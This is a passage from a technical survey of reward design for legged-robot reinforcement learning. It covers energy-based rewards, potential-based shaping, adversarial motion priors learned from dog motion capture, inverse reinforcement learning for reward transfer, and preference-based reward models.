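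Most of these methods aim for a finished policy that respects the limits. Violations during training do no harm in simulation, but they matter if a real robot does the learning. The method in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* reduces the weight on the task relative to the penalties whenever the robot nears a limit. With this method, a physical quadruped learned to walk from scratch in under an hour without falling.

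### Energy in place of gait terms

Animals choose gaits that save energy, so a reward that penalizes energy use might produce a good gait without terms for air time or foot timing. Tan's Minitaur galloped with a reward of distance minus energy, but it only ran in one direction. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), from the RMA team, extended the idea to commanded speeds with a reward that combined velocity tracking and energy use.

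An energy reward alone may not be enough. A group at Berkeley tried an adaptive one on the Go1 and found that it didn't sufficiently regulate the robot's movement, so they multiplied it by a second factor built from penalties, mainly for safety and motor limits. They left out gait-specific terms so that the robot could choose its own gait.

The weight on energy also remains a problem. If the policy maximizes $J - \lambda F$, where $J$ is the task return and $F$ is the energy used, a robot can score well by hardly moving. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (2024), address this with Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), a method that had previously helped programs explore Atari games. It gives the task strict priority:

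$$\min_\pi F(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')$$

EIPO looks for the policy that uses the least energy among those that do the task as well as possible. Since nobody knows the best possible task score in advance, it trains two policies side by side. One receives only the task reward and serves as a benchmark. The other maximizes $\alpha J - F$, where $\alpha$ is a Lagrange multiplier. If the second policy scores below the benchmark on the task, $\alpha$ rises to give the task more weight, and if it scores above, $\alpha$ falls to give saving energy more weight.

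The team tested this on a Go1 that had to run straight ahead as fast as possible. In simulation, EIPO reached a peak of 2.86 m/s. Ordinary PPO reached 2.12 m/s with no energy term and between 1.37 and 1.64 m/s with eight different energy weights. On the real robot, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 m/s and was still accelerating when the run ended, while a PPO policy reached about 1.5 m/s. The team judged the 2.12 m/s PPO policy too unsafe to run on hardware and used one of the slower ones instead, which explains part of the real-world gap.

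It seems odd that a robot trained to save energy as well should outrun one trained only for speed, because if training always found the best policy, EIPO could at most match the benchmark. The result implies that PPO with the speed reward alone got stuck well short of the robot's top speed, and that the changing energy term helped training find a faster policy. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the adaptive weight is responsible, and that saving energy may improve exploration or make it easier to tell which actions helped.

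The benefits were less clear when the robot followed speed commands. On flat ground, EIPO scored higher on the task than PPO at every command up to 1 m/s, but PPO with a tuned energy weight used less energy at low speeds. On ground with bumps up to 15 cm, EIPO did better on the task above 0.4 m/s and used less energy. In a harder test with a wide range of commands, EIPO with only task and energy terms performed about as well as PPO with a full hand-written reward. It was better at high forward speeds and worse in fast turns. On the real Go1, this policy kept its feet on the ground longer at low speed and galloped at top speed, although its reward had no term for either gait.

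### Potential-based shaping

Engineers add many reward terms only to help the robot learn, such as a bonus for an upright trunk. The trouble is that the robot may then pursue the bonus at the expense of the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add such hints without changing which policy is best. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ that scores the robot's state $s$, for example by how upright the trunk is, and at each time step add

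$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The robot then earns points for becoming more upright and loses them for tipping over, instead of earning points continuously for being upright.

The proof is short. Over an endless attempt, the added terms contribute this much to the return:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big]+\dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

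Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, and the last term shrinks to zero as the sum gets longer if $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy doesn't control the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. If an attempt can end in a fall, $\Phi$ must also be zero in the final state, because otherwise the total would depend on when and how the attempt ended. Some learned reward models use differences in score as the whole reward, in which case there is no underlying task reward whose ranking of policies could be preserved.

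In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potential-based rewards on a simulated MIT Humanoid learning to run, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They added rewards for upright posture, body height and leg joint position, either as ordinary bonuses or in potential-based form. Earlier studies on simpler problems had reported that the potential-based form made learning much faster. Here it was only marginally faster, but the variance over ten runs was lower, at 0.95 compared with 1.91 for ordinary bonuses.

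The larger benefit of potential-based hints was that their weights needed less careful tuning. The team varied each hint's weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. With ordinary bonuses, large weights made the robot pursue the bonuses at the expense of the task. The posture bonus hurt performance most, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based hints gave similar results across most of the range.

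The experiment departs from the theory in one respect. The exact formula made training unstable, so the team removed $\gamma$ from the shaping term while keeping a discount factor of 0.99 in PPO. The cancellation is then incomplete:

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The last part is an ordinary bonus at $1-0.99$, or 1%, of the stated weight. Even at ten times its tuned weight of 1, the posture hint is therefore equivalent to an ordinary bonus with a weight of only 0.1, compared with 10 for tracking speed. The ordinary posture bonus reached a weight of 50 in the same test. This difference in effective weight could by itself explain much of the tolerance.

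A hint that leaves the best policy unchanged is also a poor way to enforce a particular style. The target body height was 0.60 metres. The robot with the ordinary bonus ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, and the one with the potential-based hint ran at 0.639 metres. Hints can still affect the style that training happens to find. Without any hints, the robot often ran with its legs turned inward, and both kinds of hint corrected this. Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential-based form wherever possible, but a limit on height would work better for a robot that must stay low under an obstacle.

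### One policy for many weightings

All these methods fix the balance between aims before the robot leaves the simulator. Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, leave part of that choice to whoever operates the robot. They call the operator's setting a "preference", but it has nothing to do with preference queries. It is a list of three weights, for tracking, stability and efficiency, that add up to 1. During training, the reward is

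$$r = w_{\text{track}}\,r_{\text{track}} + w_{\text{stab}}\,r_{\text{stab}} + w_{\text{eff}}\,r_{\text{eff}} + r_{\text{prior}}$$

where $r_{\text{prior}}$ holds fixed terms for foot air time, balanced use of the feet and normal joint positions.

The program draws new weights at random for each simulated Go2 and keeps them for 50 time steps, or one second. The policy receives the weights alongside its sensor readings, so it learns which movements suit which weighting. No weight drops below 0.1, because a robot with no reward for tracking might never learn to walk. The critic predicts a separate return for each of the three aims. A small extra term in training encourages the policy to act differently when the weights differ, since it could otherwise ignore them.

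In simulation, the team tried 100 weightings. Raising a weight usually improved the matching score, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, and the robot fell in 7.5% of attempts, mostly at extreme settings. A single policy also compared well with four specialists, each trained for one weighting. It fell in 8.4% of attempts, versus 12.6% for the specialists, although the stability specialist was still the best at stability.

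The team then ran the policy on a real Go2 and replayed the same recorded commands under four settings. Three settings gave one aim a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, and the fourth was balanced. The table gives averages over five trials.

| Setting | Speed error (m/s) | Position error (m) | Energy (J/m) | Peak tilt (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.444 | 0.534 | 124.6 | 0.196 |
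| Tracking | 0.493 | 0.405 | 169.6 | 0.281 |
| Stability | 0.428 | 0.538 | 132.4 | 0.158 |
| Efficiency | 0.444 | 0.624 | 102.3 | 0.187 |

The efficiency setting used 18% less energy per metre than the balanced one, and the stability setting reduced the peak tilt by 19%. The tracking setting is harder to interpret, because it rewards matching the commanded speed and turning rate yet had the largest speed error of the four. It reduced the drift in position by 24% but used 36% more energy. Mousa and colleagues attribute this to more aggressive corrections, which increase the momentary speed error but keep the robot closer to its intended path. They also report larger improvements, of up to 30% in energy, 39% in position error and 59% in tilt, but these come from runs that people steered by joystick, so the commands differed between settings and the comparison is weaker.

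### What engineers still have to specify

Engineers who use constraints choose limits instead of weights. Some limits, such as the permitted joint speeds and torques, can come straight from the robot's description file. Others require judgement. Kim's team had to prescribe the timing of the gait, lower the foot clearance to 5 cm for the smallest robots, and set Atlas's hip range by watching videos of it walking. A limit in joules is easier to understand than a weight, but it may also need a search. Each search for BRUCE's energy limit took about four hours, and the result depended on speed (60 J at 0.1 m/s and 80 J at 0.2 m/s). The reward also still had twelve weighted terms.

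EIPO needs a task reward and a formula for energy. The formula for the Go1 includes mechanical power, heat in the motors and a constant drain on the battery, with values fitted to the real robot. It also includes a bonus of 200 for every time step survived, because otherwise the robot could save energy by falling early. The team still had to choose the starting balance between task and energy by hand, and used 0.005 on flat ground and 0.0002 on rough ground.

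Potential-based shaping makes hints safer to add but does not change the underlying reward. Jeon's team first tuned eight ordinary terms until the humanoid ran reasonably well before adding the hints. If those eight terms reward the wrong behaviour, shaping will not correct the mistake.

PROMO has three weights for the operator and eleven more that an engineer must set, eight inside the three aims and three in the fixed terms. In a separate test, the robot fell in 6% of attempts with the fixed terms, 13% without them, and 22% when the team made them a fourth aim for the operator to weight. The balance between the three aims depends on earlier tuning. Multiplying the stability and efficiency terms by two to five, relative to tracking, made the robot walk worse and respond less reliably to the operator's weights.

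## A style reward learned from a few seconds of dog motion

With constraints and shaping, the engineer still has to describe a good gait in formulas. The alternative is to supply an example. Escontrela and colleagues trained a neural network on 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd. They used the network's output as the style reward for a Unitree A1, in place of 13 hand-written terms. The resulting policy followed speed commands about as accurately as one trained with the hand-written terms, and it used less energy.

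The method, adversarial motion priors (AMP), comes from computer animation. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) developed it in *AMP* so that simulated characters could carry out a task in the style of a set of recorded clips, such as running like a person or shambling like a zombie. An older approach, motion tracking, rewards a character for matching a particular frame of one clip at each moment. Tracking copies a clip more closely, with an average error in joint position of 1.9 cm on a simulated dog's trot, compared with 2.6 cm for AMP. But a walking robot has to turn and change speed on command, often in ways that no clip shows. AMP allows this because it scores only how much a movement resembles the clips in general.

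### Turning a dog's motion into a robot's

A German Shepherd and an A1 have different proportions, so the dog's joint angles must be converted for the robot, a step called retargeting. The recording gives the positions of points on the dog's body over time, and inverse kinematics finds the robot joint angles that produce a matching pose. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (Zhang, Miki et al., 2025) uses a similar procedure for ANYmal, matching the neck, pelvis and feet. For the A1, Escontrela's team then calculated the foot positions from the joint angles, and the velocities from the differences between successive frames.

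The result is a series of poses and velocities for an A1 that moves like a dog. The motors might not be able to produce all of this motion, since retargeting matches poses without accounting for forces. The clips also contain no motor commands, so the style reward can only use pairs of successive states, called transitions.

The dog paces (moving both legs on one side together), trots, canters and turns in place. The 4.5 seconds of motion contain only about 135 transitions at the policy's rate of 30 decisions a second. In training, 5,280 simulated copies of the robot accumulated 4 billion time steps, or 4.2 years of walking, over 16 hours on one graphics card. Each attempt began from a randomly chosen frame of the clips, so the robot practised the middle of a canter before it could start one by itself.

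### A network that tells the dog from the robot

The learned part of the reward is a network called the discriminator, $D$. It takes in a transition and outputs a number, which training pushes towards 1 for the dog's transitions and towards −1 for the robot's. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{dog}}\big[(D-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[(D+1)^2\big] + \frac{w_{\text{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{dog}}\big[\lVert\nabla D\rVert^2\big]$$

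where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over samples and the weight $w_{\text{gp}}$ is 10. The style reward is then

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\ 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

A transition with $D = 1$ gets the full reward of 1. The reward is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ when $D = 0$ and $1 - 0.25 \times 4 = 0$ when $D = -1$.

A short calculation shows what these scores mean. Suppose a certain kind of transition occurs with frequency $p_d$ in the dog's data and $p_r$ in the robot's. Leaving aside the last term of the loss, the best output for that transition is

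$$D = \frac{p_d - p_r}{p_d + p_r}$$

and substituting this into the style reward gives $1 - f^2$, where $f = p_r/(p_d+p_r)$ is the robot's share of such transitions. A movement that only the robot makes earns nothing. One that both make equally often earns 0.75, so even a perfect imitation of the dog would earn 0.75 per time step and not 1. The highest rewards go to movements that the dog makes and the robot seldom does.

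After every batch of 126,720 robot transitions, PPO updates the policy to earn more reward, and the discriminator trains on the new data. As the robot moves more like the dog, the obvious differences between their motions disappear and the discriminator has to rely on subtler ones. The reward function therefore keeps changing during training, whereas a hand-written reward changes only when an engineer schedules it.

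Training two networks against each other is often unstable, and two features of the loss help to control this. The first is squared error. Earlier versions used a classifier whose output flattens once it is confident, which leaves the policy with almost no slope to follow. The second is the last term, the gradient penalty, which penalizes the discriminator if its output slopes at the dog's own transitions. If the score kept rising as a foot went higher than the dog's, for example, the policy would overshoot the dog's gait and then swing back. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the gradient penalty mattered more than any other component, and performance fluctuated widely without it.

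Escontrela's paper writes the gradient in this penalty with the symbol $\phi$, which it also uses for the network's weights, so the formula is easy to misread. The original AMP paper makes clear that the penalty applies to the gradient with respect to the discriminator's inputs, not its weights.

An engineer also has to choose those inputs, and reward hacking is still possible with a learned style reward. Peng's team used joint angles, joint velocities, the body's velocity and the positions of the hands and feet. When they left out the velocities, a character meant to imitate a roll learned to hold one pose on the ground. Even with the velocities, a character meant to do a front flip shuffled forwards instead, which kept it from falling.

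### What stayed hand-written

A dog clip contains no information about where an operator wants the robot to go, so Escontrela's team wrote the velocity-tracking reward by hand. Its form is close to that of the legged_gym terms:

$$r_{\text{task}} = w_v\, e^{-\lVert \mathbf{v}^*_{xy} - \mathbf{v}_{xy}\rVert} + w_\omega\, e^{-|\omega^*_z - \omega_z|}$$

$$r = 0.35\,r_{\text{task}} + 0.65\,r_{\text{style}}$$

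During training, the commanded forward speed ranged from −1 to 2 m/s, with sideways speeds of up to 0.3 m/s and turns of up to 90 degrees a second. The engineers also chose the split between the task and style rewards, the weight of the gradient penalty, and the randomization of friction, mass and motor strength. The discriminator replaced the list of style terms and their 13 weights.

The style reward should also discourage standing still. With a command of 0.4 m/s, a motionless robot gets $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$ of the reward for tracking speed. But it would lose nearly all the style reward, because none of the clips shows the dog standing.

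### Learned style, hand-written style and no style

In simulation, the team trained one A1 policy with the learned style reward, one with the hand-written style terms from the legged_gym reward, and one with only the task reward. The table gives each policy's average speed and mechanical cost of transport.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured speed, learned style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
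| Measured speed, hand-written style | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Measured speed, no style | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport, learned style | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport, hand-written style | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, no style | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

The policy with no style reward tracked speed best, with errors of 0.02 m/s or less. It moved by vibrating its feet against the ground at high speed and with large torques, which exploits the simulator's inaccurate model of contact. For a 12 kg robot, the figures at 0.4 m/s imply about 690 watts of mechanical power, compared with 45 watts for the learned style. At 1.6 m/s the power was about 980 watts. Quadrupling the speed raised the power by less than half, so most of the energy evidently went into the vibration. The team considered this policy too violent to try on a real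 A1.

The other two policies tracked about equally well. Both missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.06 m/s, but the robot with the learned style ran slow and the one with hand-written terms ran slightly fast. The learned style had a lower cost of transport at every speed, by 31%, 32%, 27% and 21% from slowest to fastest. (The paper's text gives 1.65 as the top of the range for the hand-written style, but the highest figure in its table is 1.54.)

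The policy with the learned style also worked on the physical A1. It followed speed and turning commands that rose and fell continuously, and it steered through a course with sharp turns, although the clips did not show the dog moving at those speeds. When the commanded speed jumped from 1 to 2 m/s, the robot switched from a pace to a canter, even though no term in the reward specifies a gait. Animals switch gaits in a similar way as they speed up.

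### Whether the learning or the dog saved the energy

Escontrela and colleagues attribute the saving to the dog clips, arguing that evolution made dogs efficient walkers and that the policy picked up some of that efficiency. This is plausible, but it would mean the saving came from the data rather than from the learned reward itself. The experiment can't separate the two, because the hand-written reward didn't use the clips. Separating them would take a fourth policy, trained with a hand-written reward for tracking the same clips.

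Zhang's study of ANYmal comes closest to that test. The team trained a policy to imitate animal clips without a discriminator, using a hand-written reward with terms such as the squared difference between the robot's joint angles and the animal's. They then built a rough-terrain policy on top of it. On flat ground it had a lower cost of transport than a policy trained without clips, although neither reward had a term for energy efficiency. Animal data can apparently save energy without a learned reward.

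One explanation Zhang and colleagues offer for their result is that their baseline did little to limit vertical movement and learned to jump along. They suggest that extra penalties on vertical speed or body acceleration could have made it walk more naturally. The size of the energy saving therefore depends on how good the hand-written reward is. Escontrela's baseline reward is also limited. It penalizes torque but not mechanical work, and it was meant to produce a usable gait rather than an efficient one. A hand-written energy term like those that worked on the Go1 and BRUCE might have closed some of the gap.

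The cost of transport in this comparison also comes from simulation and counts only the positive mechanical work of the joints. It leaves out the heat that motors produce when they hold a load, so the saving on a real battery could be larger or smaller. The evidence for saved labour is stronger, because a few seconds of existing data produced a gait that ran on a real robot without anyone having to tune 13 style weights.

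### Why the discriminator is hard to reuse

Peng's team trained a new discriminator for every policy. If a style reward could be saved and reused, one recording session might serve many robots and terrains. The team thought reuse should be possible in principle, because the discriminator receives no information about the task. But its negative examples all come from a policy trained on one particular task, which they warned could hinder transfer.

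The discriminator measures how the dog differs from one particular robot policy. Once that policy moves exactly like the dog, the formula for $D$ gives 0 for every transition. The style reward is then always 0.75 and no longer distinguishes good movement from bad. Fu and colleagues point out that the discriminator in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which AMP builds on, similarly outputs 0.5 for everything when the imitator is perfect. In practice, training stops before that point, and the discriminator retains some information. But a new, untrained policy will stumble in ways that neither the dog nor the old policy did, and training did not determine the discriminator's scores for those movements.

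Inverse reinforcement learning is more ambitious, since it tries to recover a reward that can train new policies elsewhere. Fu's method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the discriminator but builds the policy's own behaviour into it:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $f$ is a learned function. When the policy imitates the expert perfectly, $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but that now requires $e^f = \pi(a\mid s)$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action. Although $D$ is the same for every action, $f$ is $-0.22$ for an action that the expert takes 80% of the time and $-3.0$ for one that it takes 5% of the time.

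But $f$ still rewards the expert's actions, even where they no longer help. Adding a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state, leaves the best policy unchanged. This makes potential-based shaping safe, but it also means that we cannot tell from demonstrations whether the recovered reward contains such a term. If the term uses the state that the robot actually reaches, it is harmless in any environment. But a reward that depends on the state and the action has to predict the next state based on the original environment. In a maze, such a reward would still favor a left turn after someone had walled off the left path.

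### What adversarial inverse reinforcement learning proves

Fu's team splits the learned function into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The network $h$ absorbs the shaping, and only $g$, which depends on nothing but the state, is kept as the reward.

The theorem behind this states that $g$ will produce the right policy under any dynamics, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state. The argument is short. Suppose the learned reward is $r(s) + \varphi(s)$, where $r$ is the true reward, and that both lead to the same best policy. The difference must then be a shaping term:

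$$\varphi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side can't either, and all the states the robot could reach next from $s$ must have the same $\Phi$. If the sets of next states overlap enough to link every state to every other, $\Phi$ is the same everywhere and $\varphi$ is a constant. The learned reward then equals the true one apart from that constant. Fu's team calls such dynamics decomposable. They also prove the converse, that a learned reward must depend on the state alone if it is to work under all dynamics.

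The state-only assumption excludes most hand-written walking rewards, since they also penalize actions. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) identifies the same assumption and proposes a group of discriminators that do not depend on the dynamics. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the requirement on the dynamics as a condition on the rank of the transition probability matrix. The leftover constant is harmless in an endless task but can matter when a fall ends the attempt, as with rewards learned from comparisons. AIRL also needs the expert's actions to calculate $\pi(a\mid s)$, and the dog clips don't contain any.

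Fu's team tested the idea on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. They shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the saved reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs, scoring 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. The old GAIL policy, reused directly, scored −59 and failed to move the ant forward. In a maze with moved walls, only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently.

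So the reward did transfer, although the new policy achieved only about 40% of the score possible with the true reward. Leaving actions out of the reward also lowered performance in the original setting. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 when the reward could also depend on actions. The demonstrations, 50 per task in that comparison, came from policies trained on a known reward, so they were much easier to obtain than motion data from a dog.

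### A reward learned on flat ground and reused on rough ground

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Infer and Adapt*, tried reward transfer on a simulated Cassie. They first trained a policy to copy computed walking motions, using a hand-written imitation reward, and used its walks on flat ground as demonstrations. They then fitted a reward network to these demonstrations with inverse reinforcement learning. Their method maximizes the average reward per step instead of the discounted return, because the expert's discount factor can't be inferred from demonstrations.

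They next trained new policies from scratch on rough ground, with no further demonstrations. The baseline used a hand-written reward equal to forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, minus the size of the action. The other policies received the same reward plus the learned one.

| Terrain (maximum height) | Speed, hand-written reward (m/s) | Speed with learned reward added (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
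| Random bumps (0.2 m) | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Gradually rougher ground (0.3 m) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Gravel (0.1 m) | 0.41 | 0.91 |

Adding the learned reward at least doubled the speed on each terrain, and the baseline's movement was jerkier. The network evidently held information about walking that was useful beyond flat ground. The guarantee from Fu's theorem does not cover this transfer, because the learned reward depends on actions as well as states.

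The comparison is weaker evidence about learned rewards in general, because the baseline reward is a weak one with only three terms. Its only style term is a bonus for staying upright. It has no terms for the feet or for sudden changes in the commands, both of which the legged_gym reward covers. In these tests, the learned reward was also always added to the hand-written one. The network's inputs include the flat-ground reference motion, so some of the benefit may have come from staying close to that reference.

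The faster robot also had new faults. It hopped, with both feet briefly off the ground at each step, and it drifted sideways. To find out what the network was rewarding, Wu and colleagues fitted a second, simpler network to it, because a standard analysis tool gave no meaningful results on the original. Sideways velocity, pelvis pitch and the forces on the feet came out as most important. A hand-written reward would not have needed the second network, because an engineer can read its terms directly. The team then added three hand-written terms that kept the pelvis orientation, its pitch and the body's velocity close to their flat-ground values, which reduced the hopping.

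### Collapse onto a single gait

The most persistent fault of motion priors on quadrupeds is mode collapse, in which the policy imitates only a small part of the data. A policy that trots well already scores well at every step, and to learn to pace it would have to pass through clumsy movements that score badly. This can happen even though the AMP reward, in theory, favours movements that the robot underuses. Mode collapse, which Peng's team reported in 2021, can keep the robot from using a gait that would suit the task better.

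The choice of clips also limits what the robot can do. Peng's team trained simulated humanoids to move at commanded speeds between 1 and 5 m/s. Humanoids trained with clips of walking, jogging and running achieved 90% of the maximum task reward, while those trained with only walking clips achieved 46% because they never ran.

A direct remedy is to label the clips. Huang, Xie and Li (2025), in *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors*, trained one policy for a Unitree Go2 to trot, pace, bound and pronk (jump off all four feet at once). The policy and the discriminator are both given the operator's choice of gait, so a trot earns little when the command is to pace. Another network predicts the gait from the robot's movement, and the policy earns an extra reward, weighted at 0.3, when the prediction matches the command.

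Standard AMP failed to learn several gaits from the same data. Without the label in the discriminator, the gaits blended into each other. Without the additional network, the policy could handle two gaits but confused them when there were more. The paper reports only whether each version worked, not how often, so it doesn't show how reliable the remedy is. The full version switched smoothly between gaits on a real Go2. Its clips came from a model-based controller walking on flat ground, so they required no animal recordings or retargeting. Labelling them was trivial because the controller produces each gait on request.

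Zhang's team trained one policy to imitate walking, pacing and cantering on flat ground. A second policy chooses among these gaits and adds a correction to each joint, so that the robot can cope with terrain absent from the animal data. In simulation, the robot reached its goal in 84 of 100 attempts going up stairs with 25 cm steps and in 81 of 100 on random boxes. The method also worked on a real ANYmal, both indoors and outdoors. The team had avoided a discriminator partly to prevent mode collapse, but the second policy still tended to settle on one of the three gaits and rely on corrections.

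The corrections bring back the problem of tuning reward weights. The team tried six weights, from 0 to 100, for the penalty on the corrections' size. Above 10, the robot struggled on high steps and steep slopes. Below 0.001, it stopped moving like an animal even on flat ground. Because the team started from animal motion, it did not have to add more terms to prevent jumping, but the second policy's reward still has 13 terms, including hand-written penalties on torque, collisions and foot forces.

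### When the discriminator gives no signal

Another weakness appears early in training, when the robot's flailing looks nothing like a dog's motion. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), a review of imitation methods, notes that the discriminator can become overconfident at this stage and classify every transition correctly. In the A1's reward, $D$ would then be about −1 for everything the robot does, and the style reward would be zero whether a movement was slightly or completely wrong. Starting attempts from frames of the dog's motion helps, because the robot then spends at least a moment in doglike states.

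Researchers working on humanoids have proposed more thorough solutions. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discriminator with a reward learned from paths that connect the robot's current movements to the expert's. This reward gives the policy a direction in which to improve even when the two are far apart, and it is retrained before each policy update.

Score-matching motion priors, which *ExpertGen* (2026) describes, keep the reward fixed. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns from expert behaviour and is then frozen. During policy training, the program adds random noise to the robot's behaviour and has the model estimate that noise. The estimate is more accurate when the behaviour resembles the expert's, so a small error earns a high reward. The same model can be reused for several policies without the original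 data, whereas a discriminator is hard to reuse because it depends on one policy. However, a frozen model of a dog on flat ground still contains no information about stairs. Discriminators also remain in use. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) adds an adapter to an ordinary AMP discriminator and keeps updating the discriminator throughout training.

### Motion without forces

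Motion clips record how a body moves but not the forces involved. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, kept the adversarial training but gave the discriminator momentum, contact forces and the motion of the centre of mass instead of joint movements. The reference data came from trajectory optimization, which computes physically consistent motions. Compared with one trained with AMP, their humanoid withstood pushes about 17% stronger at an 80% success rate, recovered in roughly half the time and had 35% lower velocity-tracking error. Joint movements may therefore be the wrong thing to imitate when a robot must withstand pushes.

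A strong style reward can also limit how a robot moves. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a motion prior sped up the learning of periodic gaits such as walking, but suggests that too strong a prior can keep a robot from making the large movements that jumping needs. Its method therefore applies AMP only to some gaits. Researchers still have to choose those gaits, just as Escontrela's team had to choose the reward weights, 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task.

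Animal data is also limited, because recording a new movement requires an animal that will perform it. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) instead uses a video generator to produce footage of a quadruped from which the robot can learn. The animal's appearance can drift from frame to frame in generated footage, so the method needs an extra loss term during training to keep it consistent.

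## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Motion clips are limited to gaits that some animal or controller already performs, but people can also judge gaits they have never seen. Christiano and colleagues (2017) introduced a method that turns such judgements into a reward. With it, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 preference queries, which the researchers answered in under an hour. Applying the method to real walking robots has been slow, partly because it takes so many queries. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number for the ANYmal quadruped to a few hundred, mainly by asking people to compare gaits that they can tell apart.

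### Getting more from each answer

Researchers usually compare new methods of this kind with two older ones. The first, *PEBBLE* (2021), starts by rewarding the policy for reaching as many different states as possible. This happens before anyone answers a query, so the first clips show varied movement. PEBBLE then trains the policy with soft actor-critic. Because soft actor-critic reuses old data, PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored time step whenever the reward model changes. A simulated quadruped still needed 1,400 queries to learn to walk. When the researchers answered the queries themselves, 200 were enough to teach a quadruped to wave a leg.

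*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) extends PEBBLE by adding preference labels that don't require a person. When the reward model predicts which of two clips a person would prefer with at least 99% confidence (99.9% on some tasks), SURF treats the prediction as a person's answer. It also trims the clips at random, on the assumption that slightly shortening them doesn't change which one a person prefers. On a simulated window-opening task, SURF did as well with 400 queries as a policy trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. SURF also beat PEBBLE on three simulated locomotion tasks, with 100 or 1,000 queries.

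In SURF's experiments, a script answered the queries. It looked up the true reward of both clips and picked the clip with the higher one, even when the two were too similar for a person to tell which was better.

### Why one policy produces near-identical pairs

In PEBBLE and SURF, both clips in a query come from the same policy. Each update starts from the previous policy, so the robot's behaviour changes gradually, even after the reward model has changed. Kadokawa's team calls this policy bias. If the robot has learned to walk with its body 55 cm off the ground, nearly all recent clips will show about that height, and a person who would prefer 45 cm may never see a clip that shows it.

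The usual way of choosing queries can make this worse. Christiano's team trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. *SENIOR* (2025) points out that the models may be uncertain about a clip because the robot hardly moves in it, which also makes the clip hard for a person to judge. *CLARIFY* (2025) and *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues) also identify clips that look alike as a main obstacle for the method.

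*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) provides separate evidence that it helps to show annotators clips they can tell apart. It trained three policies at once. One was trained only on the learned reward, and the other two also received a bonus for behaving recognizably differently, as long as they scored at least 90% as well as the first. When a simulated annotator always answered correctly, the three policies did about as well on locomotion tasks as the best single-policy method. When the annotator instead answered at random whenever two clips were within 10% of each other in true reward, PB² scored about 750 on a simulated two-legged walker, compared with about 400 for the best single-policy method and 350 for PEBBLE. The advantage on these tasks therefore came mostly from avoiding pairs that the annotator could not judge. Giving each policy its own reward model, without the bonus, made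 almost no difference.

### How DAPPER chooses what to compare

DAPPER discards the policy after every update of the reward model and trains a new one from scratch. It keeps all the finished policies, and every query compares a clip from the newest one with a clip from an older one. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a new policy until its reward stops improving.
2. Ask ten queries, with "can't decide" as a permitted answer.
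3. Update two networks with the answers.

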